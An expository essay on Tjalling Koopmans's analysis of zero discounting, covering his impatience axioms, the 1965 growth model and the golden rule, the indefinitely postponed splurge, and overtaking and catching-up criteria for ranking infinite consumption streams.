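# Koopmans on zero discounting: when an endless future has no best growth path

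## Equal weight for all generations, and the 1960 impatience theorem

Economists who study growth ask how much a society should consume now and how much it should invest for later. The answer depends on how much weight the society gives to the welfare of people living at different dates, and it is harder to find when the future has no end. Tjalling Koopmans, a Dutch-American economist who shared the 1975 Nobel memorial prize, asked whether a planner facing an endless future can give every generation equal weight and still identify a best plan. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, proved that a utility function over endless consumption programmes that meets a few plausible conditions must imply a preference for earlier satisfactions over later ones, at least for broad classes of programmes. In a 1965 paper, printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development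 planning*, he found that a simple growth model with a zero discount rate has a best path if the planner counts welfare per head, but none if the planner weights each date's welfare by a population that grows for ever.

A programme, or consumption path, lists how much people consume at each date from now on, without end. The utility discount rate ρ, also called the rate of pure time preference, is the rate at which welfare counts for less merely because it comes later. When ρ = 0, welfare at every date has equal weight.

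### The case against discounting welfare

The Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey began the formal study of the question in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928). He set ρ to zero in his main analysis, arguing that discounting later enjoyments is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". Twenty years later the Oxford economist Roy Harrod called the practice "a polite expression for rapacity and the conquest of reason by passion". Heal quotes the two remarks together in *Discounting*. The reasoning behind them, as Asheim and Buchholz (2000) observe in *The Malleability of Undiscounted Utilitarianism as a Criterion of Intergenerational Justice*, is that hardly anyone would deny equal consideration to equal individuals living at the same time, and a different date of birth doesn't seem a good reason to do so.

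Ramsey calculated that even a discount rate of about three-quarters of one per cent a year makes welfare today count for twice as much as the same welfare a century later, and four times as much as the same welfare two centuries later.

The objection applies to discounting welfare and leaves the discounting of goods alone. Ramsey already separated the two, and Heal gives the usual formula:

consumption discount rate = ρ + ηg

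Here g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how fast the value of an extra unit falls as people get richer (if η = 1, doubling consumption halves that value). Suppose ρ = 0, η = 1 and consumption grows at 2% a year. People 35 years from now will consume about twice as much as people today, so an extra unit will do them half as much good. *Discounting for Public Policy* (Greaves 2017) defines the discount factor for consumption as the amount it is worth giving up today to gain one unit later. In this example that amount is half a unit, even though the planner treats both generations alike.

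The consumption discount rate can also be zero when ρ is positive. Heal considers a society that lives off a fixed stock of a resource and produces nothing. On the path that maximises discounted welfare, an extra unit of the resource is worth the same at every date, so the consumption discount rate is zero however high ρ is. But if ρ is positive, consumption still shrinks every year, so a zero consumption discount rate is not evidence of fairness between generations.

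Equal weights create a technical problem. If welfare stays above some fixed positive level, its undiscounted sum over an endless future is infinite. The streams (1, 1, 1, ...) and (2, 2, 2, ...) both add up to infinity, so their totals don't show which is better, even though the second is higher at every date. If the first period has a weight of 1 and each later weight is 0.99 times the previous one, the totals are 100 and 200, which rank the streams correctly. Heal treats this as the practical reason for discounting, which turns the choice of a path into an ordinary maximisation problem.

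Ramsey got round the difficulty by assuming that welfare has a ceiling, which he called Bliss, and minimising the total shortfall from it. If the shortfalls run 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, they add up to 8. A path that stays one unit below Bliss for ever has an infinite total shortfall, so it ranks below the first path. This method gives all generations equal weight, but it works only if the economy can reach the ceiling or approach it fast enough to keep the total shortfall finite.

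### The five postulates

Koopmans began with conditions that a utility function over whole programmes might reasonably meet, and worked out what they imply about timing. The function gives each programme a number U(x1, x2, x3, ...), where x1 is consumption in the first period and x2 in the second. Only the order of these numbers matters, and Koopmans did not assume at the outset that U is a sum of separate period utilities. *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, a page on the HET Website, an online guide to the history of economic thought, goes through the conditions in turn.

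The first requirement is continuity, which means that programmes that differ only slightly must have nearly the same utility. Koopmans measured the difference between two programmes by the largest gap in any single period. By that measure, a programme offering 100 units in every period is close to one offering 99.99 in every period, but far from one offering 100 for a million years and then nothing.

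Sensitivity requires that a change in the first period alone can sometimes change the utility of the whole path. This excludes a rule that ranks paths only by the level at which consumption eventually settles. Such a rule would treat (0, 5, 5, 5, ...) and (5, 5, 5, 5, ...) as equally good, even though the first generation starves in the first path.

No complementarity between periods means that the ranking of first-period options does not depend on what follows, and the ranking of futures does not depend on what happens in the first period. If a year of rice is better than a year of maize when good harvests follow, it is also better when bad harvests follow. This is a strong assumption, because people form habits and a lean year may be worse after a feast. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, reports that Koopmans regarded the condition as convenient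 for the investigation rather than realistic.

Stationarity means that if two programmes have the same first period, the planner can delete it, move everything else one period earlier, and get the same ranking. So (3, 5, 1, 1, ...) is better than (3, 1, 6, 1, ...) exactly if (5, 1, 1, ...) is better than (1, 6, 1, ...). Ramsey had argued similarly that a discount rate, if there is one, must be constant. With a higher rate for the first fifty years, people in his day and people in 2000 would have disagreed about how to compare enjoyments in 2000 with enjoyments in 2050. Stationarity is the most contested of the five as a description of how people choose, but it contains no bias towards the present by itself, since a planner who compares undiscounted totals over a finite number of periods also satisfies it.

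The last postulate is that a best and a worst programme exist. If consumption in every period must lie between 0 and 10, the best programme would be ten units for ever and the worst would be nothing for ever. The postulate keeps all utilities between two finite numbers.

### How impatience follows

No complementarity means that first-period consumption affects the ranking only through a number of its own, u(x1), and that everything later enters only through one other number. By stationarity, that other number ranks futures just as U would rank them if they began today, so U itself can do the job. The result is a recursive form:

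U(x1, x2, x3, ...) = V(u(x1), U(x2, x3, ...))

The function V combines the present period's utility with the utility of the remaining future, and increases with both. The discounted sum is the special case V = u(x1) + αU(x2, x3, ...), where the discount factor α is between 0 and 1.

Impatience, in Koopmans's sense, is a preference for having the better period first. An impatient planner chooses (8, 3, 5, 5, ...) over (3, 8, 5, 5, ...). It is not obvious why the postulates should imply this preference.

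A constant programme (x, x, x, ...) shows the mechanism. Raise consumption a little in every period, for ever, and call the resulting gain in utility G. Part of G comes directly from the first period; call that part D. The rest comes from the improved future. But the future after the first period is the same constant programme over again, so its utility also rises by G, and it contributes αG, where α is now the rate at which V rises with the utility of the future. Hence G = D + αG, or

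(1 − α)G = D

Both D and G are positive and finite, so α must be below 1. It is also the value of an extra unit in the second period relative to an extra unit in the first. If α equalled 1, D would be zero and the first period would not matter. Beals and Koopmans (1967) derive the inequality this way for differentiable utility functions in *Maximizing Stationary Utility in a Constant Technology*.

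The result is less clear-cut for programmes that are not constant, so Koopmans limited the 1960 theorem to certain broad classes of programmes. HET Website overstates it by claiming that the five axioms necessarily yield positive time preference. A stronger version needs a stronger independence condition, that comparisons involving only the first two periods do not depend on anything later. Koopmans included this condition in a 1972 version of the postulates, and Lauwers explains that the planner must then maximise a discounted sum of period utilities. Impatience then holds for every programme, because putting the better of two periods first gains (1 − α) times the difference between their utilities, which is always positive.

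Even the stronger theorem does not support any particular discount rate. Every α strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies the postulates, so a rate of a millionth of one per cent is as acceptable as 3%. The choice makes a large practical difference. In a table that Lauwers reproduces, a dollar invested today must return about $16 in year 200 to be worthwhile at a rate of 1.4%, and about $206 at 2.7%.

Koopmans's axioms also had technical gaps. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, point out that he never stated exactly which programmes the planner must be able to rank, and that his conditions unintentionally require utility in a single period to be bounded. If period utility has no upper limit and α is one half, some programme has utilities of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Each discounted term is then 2, so the sum is infinite. Their repair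 allows unbounded utility but admits only programmes with a finite discounted sum, using conditions on preferences alone. One of these, tail robustness, means roughly that if a programme is better than some constant level, it remains better when the planner replaces everything after a sufficiently distant date by that level. The repaired theorem is sound, but tail robustness already limits how much the remote future can matter, so someone who rejects discounting has reason to reject this condition too.

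### Equal treatment against continuity

The conflict with equal treatment shows up more directly in welfare streams, which list how well off each generation is. Two conditions are enough to express the ethical position. Under anonymity, swapping the welfare of two generations leaves a stream exactly as good as before. Under strong Pareto, a stream is better if at least one generation gains and none loses.

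Let stream n have welfare 1 at date n and 0 at every other date. Stream 1 is (1, 0, 0, ...), stream 2 is (0, 1, 0, ...), and so on. By anonymity, all of them are equally good. Welfare at any fixed date is eventually 0 as n grows. At date 100, for example, it is 0 from stream 101 onwards. The streams therefore approach (0, 0, 0, ...) date by date. If the ranking is continuous in this date-by-date sense, the zero stream must be as good as (1, 0, 0, ...). But strong Pareto makes (1, 0, 0, ...) better than the zero stream.

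A defender of equal treatment can reasonably reply that this proof nearly assumes its conclusion, because date-by-date closeness makes a benefit in the far future almost the same as no benefit. Koopmans's own measure, the largest one-period gap, avoids this problem. By that measure, stream n differs from the zero stream by a full unit however large n is, so the streams never get close to it and the proof fails.

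The conflict remains, however. Peter Diamond's *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (1965) examined both notions of closeness. Its best-known result, which Diamond credited to Menahem Yaari, measures closeness by the largest one-period gap. It shows that no complete and consistent ranking of all streams with welfare between 0 and 1 satisfies continuity, anonymity and strong Pareto together.

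A slightly longer argument shows why the stricter measure doesn't help. Take a stream x whose first entry is 0 and whose later entries run through all the fractions above 0 up to and including 1. Let y be the same stream with the first entry raised to 1, so that y is better by strong Pareto. Choose a large whole number m and consider the m places in x that hold 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1. Move the 1 to the first place and give each of these m places the next value down, so that the place that held 1/m receives the 0. This only rearranges m + 1 entries of x, so by anonymity the result is as good as x. It also differs from y by at most 1/m at any date. As m grows, the rearranged streams approach y, so by continuity y is only as good as x, which contradicts strong Pareto.

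### What this means for best paths

Continuity matters to a planner because, by a theorem of Karl Weierstrass, a continuous function on a compact set has a maximum. Roughly, a set is compact if every endless sequence of its members has a subsequence that closes in on a member of the set. Beals and Koopmans use this theorem to prove that their growth model has an optimal path, meaning a feasible path at least as good as every other. In each period the capital stock lies between zero and the most the economy could have accumulated by then, which makes the set of feasible paths compact in the date-by-date sense. They assume that the utility function is continuous in the same sense, so it has a maximum on this set.

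Asheim and Buchholz explain that a planner committed to equal treatment can't use this argument, because compactness and continuity don't hold together in the economies that matter. But the theorem gives only a sufficient condition for a maximum. For example, a function on the numbers from 0 to 1 that equals 1 at 1 and 0 everywhere else is discontinuous but still has a maximum.

Lauwers illustrates the same point with a forest. Generations can hold back for n periods at welfare 0.1, then cut at full rate for n periods at welfare 1, which destroys the forest and leaves welfare at 0 for ever. Or they can cut at a sustainable rate, with welfare 0.25 for ever. A plan that destroys the forest yields a total of 1.1n, which the sustainable total eventually passes, whatever n is. The sustainable plan is therefore the best of these options when judged by undiscounted running totals. By the discounted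 measure, a planner with a discount factor close to 1 can do better with one of the plans that destroy the forest, whose value can approach 0.3025, against 0.25 for the sustainable plan.

Asheim and Buchholz report a more general result from earlier work with Bertil Tungodden. They assume that shifting consumption from a richer earlier generation to a poorer later one leaves a surplus, and that the economy can sustain some constant level of consumption without waste. Then every path that wastes nothing and never declines is maximal under anonymity and strong Pareto alone, meaning that no other feasible path ranks above it, though some may not be comparable with it. Diamond's theorem is compatible with all of this because it concerns rankings of every conceivable stream, whereas a planner needs to choose only among the feasible ones.

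A planner who drops continuity can keep a complete ranking, because Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that some complete rankings satisfy both anonymity and strong Pareto. This undercuts HET Website's suggestion that if every generation counts equally then no single generation counts at all, because in Svensson's rankings a gain to any one generation, with no loss to the others, always makes the stream better. But these rankings have two serious drawbacks. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed in 2003 that no real-valued utility function can represent a ranking that satisfies anonymity and strong Pareto, even without continuity. Svensson's proof also relies on the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assume that a selection from infinitely many sets exists without giving a rule for making it.

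Such a selection is needed when, for example, the planner compares two streams by their running totals and the lead keeps switching between them forever. A complete ranking must still order the two streams, and must do so consistently for every such pair. Lauwers and William Zame showed that any complete ranking with anonymity and strong Pareto, not just Svensson's, is non-constructive, so nobody can write down an explicit rule for it. Lauwers concludes that the existence proof contributes almost nothing to the question of how to order streams, which seems right for anyone who has to choose a policy. They can still use an incomplete ranking, or a complete one on a smaller set of paths.

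In the 1965 *Study week* paper, Koopmans still expressed an ethical preference for neutrality between generations, but he accepted that no neutral utility function over all paths could meet the other postulates. He proposed to follow Ramsey and define neutral utility only on a set of eligible paths, chosen so that every path left out is clearly worse. Ramsey's eligible paths were those that approach Bliss fast enough. For a steadily growing population, Koopmans replaced Bliss with the golden rule path, where capital per worker is at the level that gives the highest consumption per head an economy can sustain forever.

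## The 1965 growth model: when a best path exists and when it does not

In *On the concept of optimal economic growth*, Koopmans (1965) tested neutrality between generations on a simple model economy before deciding whether to accept it. He called such tests "logical experiments". He warned that a planner who adopts an ethical principle without looking at the economy may search for "a nonexistent optimum".

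The economy makes a single good, which people can consume or add to the capital stock. Population and the labour force grow together at a constant rate n, technology never changes, and capital does not wear out. A worker with k units of capital produces f(k), and each further unit of capital adds less output than the one before. Part of the output, nk, goes to equip new workers to the existing standard. People consume an amount c per head, and whatever is left raises capital per worker:

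change in k = f(k) − nk − c

Suppose, as an illustration, that f(k) = 0.2√k and that population grows at 1% a year. If society holds capital per worker constant, the amounts per head are:

| Capital per worker | Yearly output | Used to equip new workers | Left to consume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 156.25 | 2.5 | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| 400 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Permanent consumption is highest at 100 units of capital, the golden rule level k*. At that level, an extra unit of capital produces just enough to supply new workers with the same extra unit, so f′(k*) = n. Above it, giving new workers the same extra capital takes more output than that capital adds. At 400 units, equipping new workers uses all output. Koopmans noted that half a dozen economists, including Edmund Phelps and Joan Robinson, had worked out the golden rule independently a few years earlier.

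### Welfare measured from the golden rule

Koopmans measured each date's welfare against the golden rule, whereas Ramsey had measured its shortfall from Bliss. Each date contributes u(c) − u(c*), where u(c) is the welfare of a person who consumes c, and c* is golden rule consumption. Unlike Bliss, this benchmark doesn't require supposing either that people could have all the goods they want or that more capital could become useless. Koopmans assumed that u always rises with consumption, rises more slowly at higher levels of consumption, and falls without limit as consumption approaches zero.

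A generation can consume more than c* only by running down capital, because f(k) − nk never exceeds c*. Excess consumption over the whole future therefore can't add up to more than the initial stock, k0. Extra consumption is worth less the richer people are, so the total welfare gained relative to the golden rule can't exceed k0 times the value of a marginal unit of consumption at c*, however far ahead the planner looks.

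Koopmans proved that for every feasible path the running total either settles at a finite number or falls towards minus infinity. He called the paths with a finite total eligible. In the illustration, staying at 25 units of capital and consuming 0.75 for ever is ineligible, because it falls short of the golden rule by the same amount every year. The planner then only has to look for the best eligible path.

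### Where an optimum exists

With ρ = 0 and welfare counted per head, exactly one optimal path exists from any starting capital stock above zero and up to the maximum (400 in the illustration). An economy that starts at the golden rule stays there. If it starts below, capital and consumption per head both rise steadily towards the golden rule, and if it starts above, both fall towards it.

This path can be hard on the early generations. Ramsey showed that on an undiscounted optimal path, the addition to capital multiplied by the value of a marginal unit of consumption always equals the current shortfall in welfare. Suppose an economy has 25 units of capital per worker and u is the logarithm of consumption. Under Ramsey's rule, people initially consume about 0.38, although they could consume 0.75 for ever, so that their descendants' consumption can approach 1.

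A planner with a positive ρ also has an optimal path, which leads to the lower capital stock at which f′(k) = n + ρ. At ρ = 1% this is 25 units, so the same economy would stay where it is. In his Nobel lecture, *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, Koopmans (1975) said that a positive rate spares the present a large sacrifice but denies distant generations a permanently higher level of consumption. He commented, "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin."

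For any negative ρ, no optimal path exists, so zero is the lowest rate that works. This rules out some impartial planners who do not discount but weight average welfare by population. Discounting multiplies the welfare of date t by e^(−ρt), while population weighting multiplies it by e^(nt). Population weighting without discounting is therefore the same as setting ρ = −n in the per-head problem, and no optimum exists. Koopmans observed that the same happens if the planner gives population size only some weight.

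A planner who weights utility by population must discount at a rate of at least n for an optimal path to exist. With population growth of 3% a year, as in an example from the Nobel lecture, the rate must be at least 3%. At exactly 3%, the discounting cancels the population weighting, and the problem is again the per-head one.

In the 1965 model, no best path exists when a zero discount rate is combined with population weights that grow forever. When utility is counted per head instead, a best path does exist at a zero rate, a result Koopmans called a "close escape for virtue". The common summary that the paper shows zero discounting alone leaves no best path is therefore wrong.

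### The splurge that never comes

The difficulty is usually called "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge", a name that Shiell (2005), in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, traces to a 1967 paper by Koopmans. The illustration above shows how the paradox arises.

Suppose the economy is at the golden rule, with a million people each consuming 1 unit a year. For one year, each of them gives up a tenth of a unit and invests it. At k*, a small extra stock per head maintains itself almost exactly, because its output is just enough to equip newcomers to the same standard. A planner can therefore leave it alone for T years and then let everyone alive consume an extra tenth of a unit. Each person gains as much as each investor gave up, but there are e^(nT) times as many people. With n = 1%, about 2.7 million people benefit if the planner waits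 100 years, and about 22 billion if the planner waits 1,000 years.

The scheme has two small drawbacks. The extra stock doesn't produce quite enough to maintain itself, but in this example the upkeep, added up over everyone who bears it, stays below one part in 4,000 of the eventual gain. People also feel the loss of a tenth more than the gain of a tenth. With logarithmic welfare the loss is 0.105 and the gain 0.095, so the total gain outweighs the sacrifice only once the population has grown by about 11%, which takes ten years. After that, every further year of waiting makes the scheme better, without limit. But if the planner waits for ever, the first generation has made its sacrifice and nobody enjoys the result, which is worse than a splurge at any date.

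Without population weighting, the ratio is 1 at every date. The loss of 0.105 exceeds the gain of 0.095 whatever T is, so the planner leaves the economy at the golden rule.

The problem remains even when the plan has an end date. Koopmans considered a slightly negative ρ and a plan for a fixed number of years that must begin and end with the golden rule stock. At ρ = −0.2% in the illustration, the best long plan builds capital up to about 156 units, holds it there while people consume 0.94, and uses up the surplus near the end. Lengthening the plan mostly adds years at 0.94, although people could have consumed 1 throughout.

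Full population weighting makes this more extreme. Consumption per head on an undiscounted path normally grows at a rate proportional to f′(k) − n, so it stops growing at the golden rule. Population weighting cancels the n, which leaves a growth rate proportional to f′(k). This is always positive here, so the economy cannot settle at any level. Shiell shows that in each finite plan consumption rises until the last day, when the capital runs out. As the horizon lengthens, people save more and more of their output for a burst of consumption that moves further away. In his Nobel lecture, Koopmans rejected a century-long horizon because it concentrates consumption at the end, which he called "irrational and arbitrary".

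### Equal weight for generations or for people

The result that a best path exists depends on reading neutrality in a per-head sense, which Koopmans said he did "tentatively and arbitrarily". This reading gives every generation equal weight, divided among its members. With 1% population growth, someone alive a century from now therefore counts about 37% as much as someone alive today.

Shiell thinks a benevolent planner cares more about people than about periods of time, and so finds population weighting more compelling. An argument by Kenneth Arrow and Mordecai Kurz, which Koopmans discussed in the lecture, supports this. If one government rules two islands, it must multiply each island's average welfare by the island's population to avoid discriminating against people on the more crowded island. Generations could be treated the same way.

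Koopmans resisted the comparison because policy can change how many people will be born. He conjectured that a planner who counts individuals would choose lower welfare per head in every generation to have more people, and he asked, "Why more people at the expense of each of them?" This is a reasonable worry about population policy, but it doesn't justify the per-head reading in the 1965 model, where population growth is fixed. Koopmans conceded that the island argument might well hold in that case.

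Koopmans concluded more broadly from the failure that an endless future "imposes mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought". He added that an infinite number of people could not be the whole explanation, since Ramsey had found a fair solution for an endless future with a constant population. The problem came from endless population growth. If growth stopped at some date, even a very distant one, the population weights would stop rising and the gain from postponement would be limited.

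### The replies at the Vatican

Koopmans presented the paper at a study week at the Vatican, which Spear and Young, in *Optimum Savings and Optimal Growth*, date to 7–14 October 1963. Luigi Pasinetti, a Cambridge economist, made the most direct objection in the discussion. He accepted the mathematics but called the conclusion about ethics fallacious. If time also ran endlessly into the past, he argued, a positive ρ would fail too in a stationary economy, because the weights grow without limit as one goes back. Only ρ = 0 would remain. By Koopmans's reasoning, people would then have no choice about how to value the future, which Pasinetti thought absurd.

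This is not a strong objection, because a planner can't choose past consumption. What happened before today is the same on every available path, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

Pasinetti's better argument was that people's valuation of the future needs to match the economy's interest rate only at the margin. Similarly, shoppers who face the same price for bread can have different tastes, because each buys bread until one more loaf is just worth its price. He argued that Koopmans had created the difficulty by using the same discount rate ρ at every level of consumption.

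Koopmans agreed that he had studied only welfare functions that add up per-head utilities and discount them at a constant rate, and said the wider question was unresolved. Elsewhere in the paper he suggested letting the discount factor vary with the level of consumption, but left open whether this would help. Pasinetti's point doesn't answer someone who thinks every person should count equally, however, because that person accepts ρ = −n at all levels of consumption on principle rather than as a convenient restriction.

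Robert Dorfman of Harvard instead questioned how the model described the economy. Koopmans had left out land, and with a fixed supply of land, a growing population would have less of it per head. Dorfman guessed that this would strengthen the case for saving now, because people today are better endowed than their successors will be. He also noted that capital wears out, and hoped that the cost of maintaining it might help with the problems of an endless horizon.

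Adding depreciation does not seem to help. Dorfman himself observed that the model can include it if n stands for population growth plus the rate at which capital deteriorates. The golden rule then requires a higher return on capital, and at that return a small extra stock per head still produces enough to maintain itself, so postponing the splurge is as attractive as before. In reply, Koopmans called depreciation a difference "in degree but not in kind". Land is a more serious omission, since output per head can't stay constant for ever if population grows without limit on a fixed area and technology doesn't improve.

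Edmond Malinvaud, a French economist whose paper follows Koopmans's in the same volume, had reached a parallel result with a similar model that divides time into separate periods. He too found an optimum at positive and zero discount rates but none at negative rates, where the planner would always prefer to put off the extra consumption a little longer. Malinvaud also tried an economy in which output is always a fixed multiple of capital, so that returns never diminish. With the utility function he used, an optimum existed in that economy only above a positive minimum discount rate, which he put at perhaps 10% a year. Koopmans's finding that an optimum exists at ρ = 0 therefore depends a good deal on diminishing returns.

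### A best path that requires too much

Even when an optimal path exists, it may require a sacrifice that few people would think fair. The simplest example has a constant population and a constant return r on capital.

Let η again measure how fast the value of an extra unit falls as people get richer. On an optimal path consumption grows at (r − ρ)/η a year, and capital must grow at the same rate. Capital K yields an income of rK, so the share of income that people save is:

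optimal saving rate = (r − ρ)/(ηr)

At ρ = 0 the saving rate is 1/η, whatever the return, so people should save half their income if η = 2. If η = 1, the rate is 100%, which leaves nothing to consume, so there is no optimum. A very small positive ρ restores an optimum, but people would still save almost all their income. With ρ = 0.1%, r = 4% and η = 1, the saving rate is 97.5%. The economist Partha Dasgupta made this figure well known in his criticism of the 2006 Stern Review on climate change, which used those values of ρ and η.

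John Rawls had objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that maximising total welfare could require heavy sacrifices from poor generations to benefit much richer ones. Arrow found equal treatment of generations reasonable in itself, but he didn't think any generation had a duty to save so much, so he accepted a positive ρ.

Asheim and Buchholz reply that a planner can moderate the sacrifice without discounting, by choosing a more concave utility function with a higher η. In the constant-return model, raising η can be equivalent to discounting. If r = 4%, a planner with ρ = 2% and η = 1 saves 50%, and so does a planner with ρ = 0 and η = 2. Consumption grows at 2% a year in both cases. Asheim and Buchholz show that in the standard growth models they study, undiscounted utilitarianism can support any path that wastes nothing and never declines, given a suitable utility function.

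The reply shows that equal weights don't necessarily mean extreme saving, but bringing the saving rate down to 20% at ρ = 0 requires η = 5. An extra unit of consumption is then worth only 1/32 as much to someone who consumes twice as much as another person. A planner who believes this about generations should presumably believe it about people alive today, and so favour far more redistribution than most governments attempt. Anyone who thinks η describes how consumption actually affects welfare also can't adjust it just to get a comfortable saving rate.

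More concavity doesn't solve the population problem in Koopmans's own economy. Consumption per head levels off at the golden rule, so later people are no richer than earlier ones, and a small enough sacrifice is still worth making for a large enough future population. The result changes if technical progress makes consumption per head grow forever at a rate x, a case Koopmans discussed only tentatively and without proofs. The return on capital at the golden rule is then n + x, while the value of an extra unit of consumption falls at ηx a year. Waiting T years multiplies the payoff by e^((n + x − ηx)T), which shrinks as T grows if (η − 1)x exceeds n.

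With n = 1%, x = 2% and η = 2, consumption postponed for 100 years is worth only about 37% as much as if it had taken place at once. Postponement is no longer worthwhile, and an optimal path exists even though every person has equal weight and ρ is zero. But with η = 1, the multiplier is again e^(nT), as in the 1965 model, no matter how fast technology improves.

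## Overtaking and catching up: comparing paths without a finite sum

Instead of measuring welfare from a benchmark, as Ramsey and Koopmans did, a planner can compare two paths directly. The method is to add up welfare on each path as far as some date T, subtract one total from the other, and see how the difference behaves as T grows. If path x has consumption x1, x2, ... and path y has consumption y1, y2, ..., the difference is

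D(T) = [u(x1) − u(y1)] + [u(x2) − u(y2)] + ... + [u(xT) − u(yT)]

By this method, the welfare stream (2, 2, 2, ...) is better than (1, 1, 1, ...) because its total after T periods is larger by T.

### Three conditions on the running difference

The German economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed the overtaking criterion in 1965. Path x is better than path y if, from some date on,

D(T) > 0 for every T

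David Gale's catching-up criterion, from 1967, allows for gaps that fade away. Path x is at least as good as path y if

lim inf D(T) ≥ 0

The lim inf is the lowest level to which D(T) keeps returning in the long run. The condition means that, for any positive margin, x eventually stops trailing y by more than that margin. An optimal path must meet this condition against every other feasible path.

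William Brock used a weaker requirement in 1970. A feasible path x is maximal if, against every feasible y,

lim sup D(T) ≥ 0

The lim sup is the highest level to which D(T) keeps returning. A rival can be ahead of a maximal path most of the time, as long as the maximal path keeps drawing level, or almost level. A path is not maximal if some rival gets ahead by a fixed amount and stays at least that far ahead. Every optimal path is therefore maximal, but a maximal path need not be optimal.

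Overtaking and catching-up can rank the same two welfare streams differently. For example, (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...) and the same stream delayed by one period, (0, 1/2, 1/4, ...), both add up to 1. The first stream's running total is always ahead, by 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, so it is better under overtaking. The two are equally good under catching-up because the gap shrinks to zero. Catching-up seems right here, since the totals are finite and equal.

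Authors use these names inconsistently. *Non-Existence of Optimal Programs in Continuous Time* (Fabbri, Faggian and Freni, 2016) uses "overtaking" for the lim inf condition and "weakly overtaking" for Brock's. *On the Euler Equation and the Transversality Condition of Overtaking Optimal Solution* (Hosoya, 2019) does the same, but notes that economists sometimes call the lim inf condition "catching-up" and Brock's "overtaking". *The limit of discounted utilitarianism* (Jonsson and Voorneveld, 2018) defines overtaking with D(T) ≥ 0 instead of D(T) > 0, so that ties count. Readers can therefore tell only from the formula which condition a theorem about "overtaking optimal" paths uses.

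### The order of dates still matters

The choice between > and ≥ determines whether two much-discussed streams, (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), can be ranked. The first stream's running total exceeds the second's by 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on. Under catching-up, the first stream is better because its total is never lower and is one unit higher at every odd date. Under von Weizsäcker's strict version of overtaking, the two are not comparable because their totals are equal at every even date.

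The second stream is the first with dates 1 and 2 swapped, dates 3 and 4 swapped, and so on. Under catching-up, any one of these swaps leaves the first stream exactly as good as before, but making all of them makes it worse. The stream (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, ...) is also a rearrangement of (1, 0, 1, 0, ...), since both contain infinitely many ones and zeros, but its running total falls behind without limit. Heal considers the overtaking approach not completely successful at treating generations equally, but good enough for most purposes.

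Some economists have proposed a stronger anonymity condition that makes the two alternating streams, (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), equally good. Jonsson and Voorneveld point out that this conflicts with stationarity and strong Pareto taken together. By stationarity, the two streams remain equally good when a zero is put in front of each, so (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) is as good as (0, 0, 1, 0, ...). Then (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) must also be as good as (0, 0, 1, 0, ...). But these two differ only in that (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) gives the first generation more, so by strong Pareto it is better. I would therefore not call catching-up's verdict a bias towards the present unless one is willing to give up stationarity or strong Pareto.

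Catching-up also leaves many pairs unranked. For example, adding a half to the front of the alternating stream gives (1/2, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...). The running total of the original minus this new stream is 1/2, −1/2, 1/2, −1/2 and so on forever, so neither stream catches up with the other. Jonsson and Voorneveld rank such pairs by calculating the discounted difference between the two streams and letting the discount factor approach 1. Here the limit is zero, so the streams are equally good. Their criterion satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto and stationarity, and it ranks every pair that catching-up ranks, although it turns some strict preferences into ties. It is still incomplete, because for some pairs the discounted difference keeps changing sign as the discount factor approaches 1.

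*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) gives each stream a value of its own, using hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small quantities as well as the ordinary real numbers. The value depends on an ultrafilter, a rule that picks, for every set of dates, either that set or its complement as the decisive one. If the odd dates are decisive, (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) is ahead of (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) by one unit, and if the even dates are decisive, the two tie. If we count a stream as better only when its value is higher under every ultrafilter, we get exactly the overtaking ranking. A single ultrafilter gives a complete ranking, but nobody can write down a suitable one explicitly. Svensson's orderings have the same problem.

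### A cake with no best plan

These criteria rank many paths whose sums diverge, but they do not ensure that a best path exists. Suppose that society has a cake of size 1, which neither grows nor spoils, that welfare in each period is u(c) = √c, and that ρ = 0. Equal shares over T periods give a total of

T × √(1/T) = √T

Four periods give 2 and a hundred periods give 10, so it is always better to spread the cake over more periods.

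Take any endless plan with two unequal slices, say 0.09 at one date and 0.01 at another. Together they give 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. If the planner evens them out at 0.05 each, they give about 0.447. Nothing else changes, so the new plan stays ahead by about 0.047 from the later of the two dates on. The new plan is therefore better under both overtaking and catching-up, and the old plan was not maximal in Brock's sense.

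Only a plan with the same slice at every date cannot be improved in this way. But equal slices of any positive size, repeated forever, would need more than one cake. The only equal-slice plan that one cake allows is to eat nothing at every date, which is the worst plan of all.

There is no best plan here because every plan is worse than some other plan by a clear margin, not because the ranking is incomplete. Completing the ranking doesn't change this. With a fixed ultrafilter, for example, the planner can compare any two plans, but evening out two slices is still always an improvement.

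Discounting does produce a best plan. With a discount factor δ, the planner gains nothing by moving a crumb between neighbouring dates only if the square root of each slice is δ times that of the slice before. Each slice is then δ² times the previous one, and for all of them to add up to 1 the first must be

first slice = 1 − δ²

The first slice is 0.19 at δ = 0.9 and about 0.02 at δ = 0.99. As δ approaches 1, it and every later slice shrink to nothing. The planner therefore can't find an undiscounted optimum by solving discounted problems and letting the discount rate fall to zero, because the optimal discounted plans approach the worst plan, which is to consume nothing in any period.

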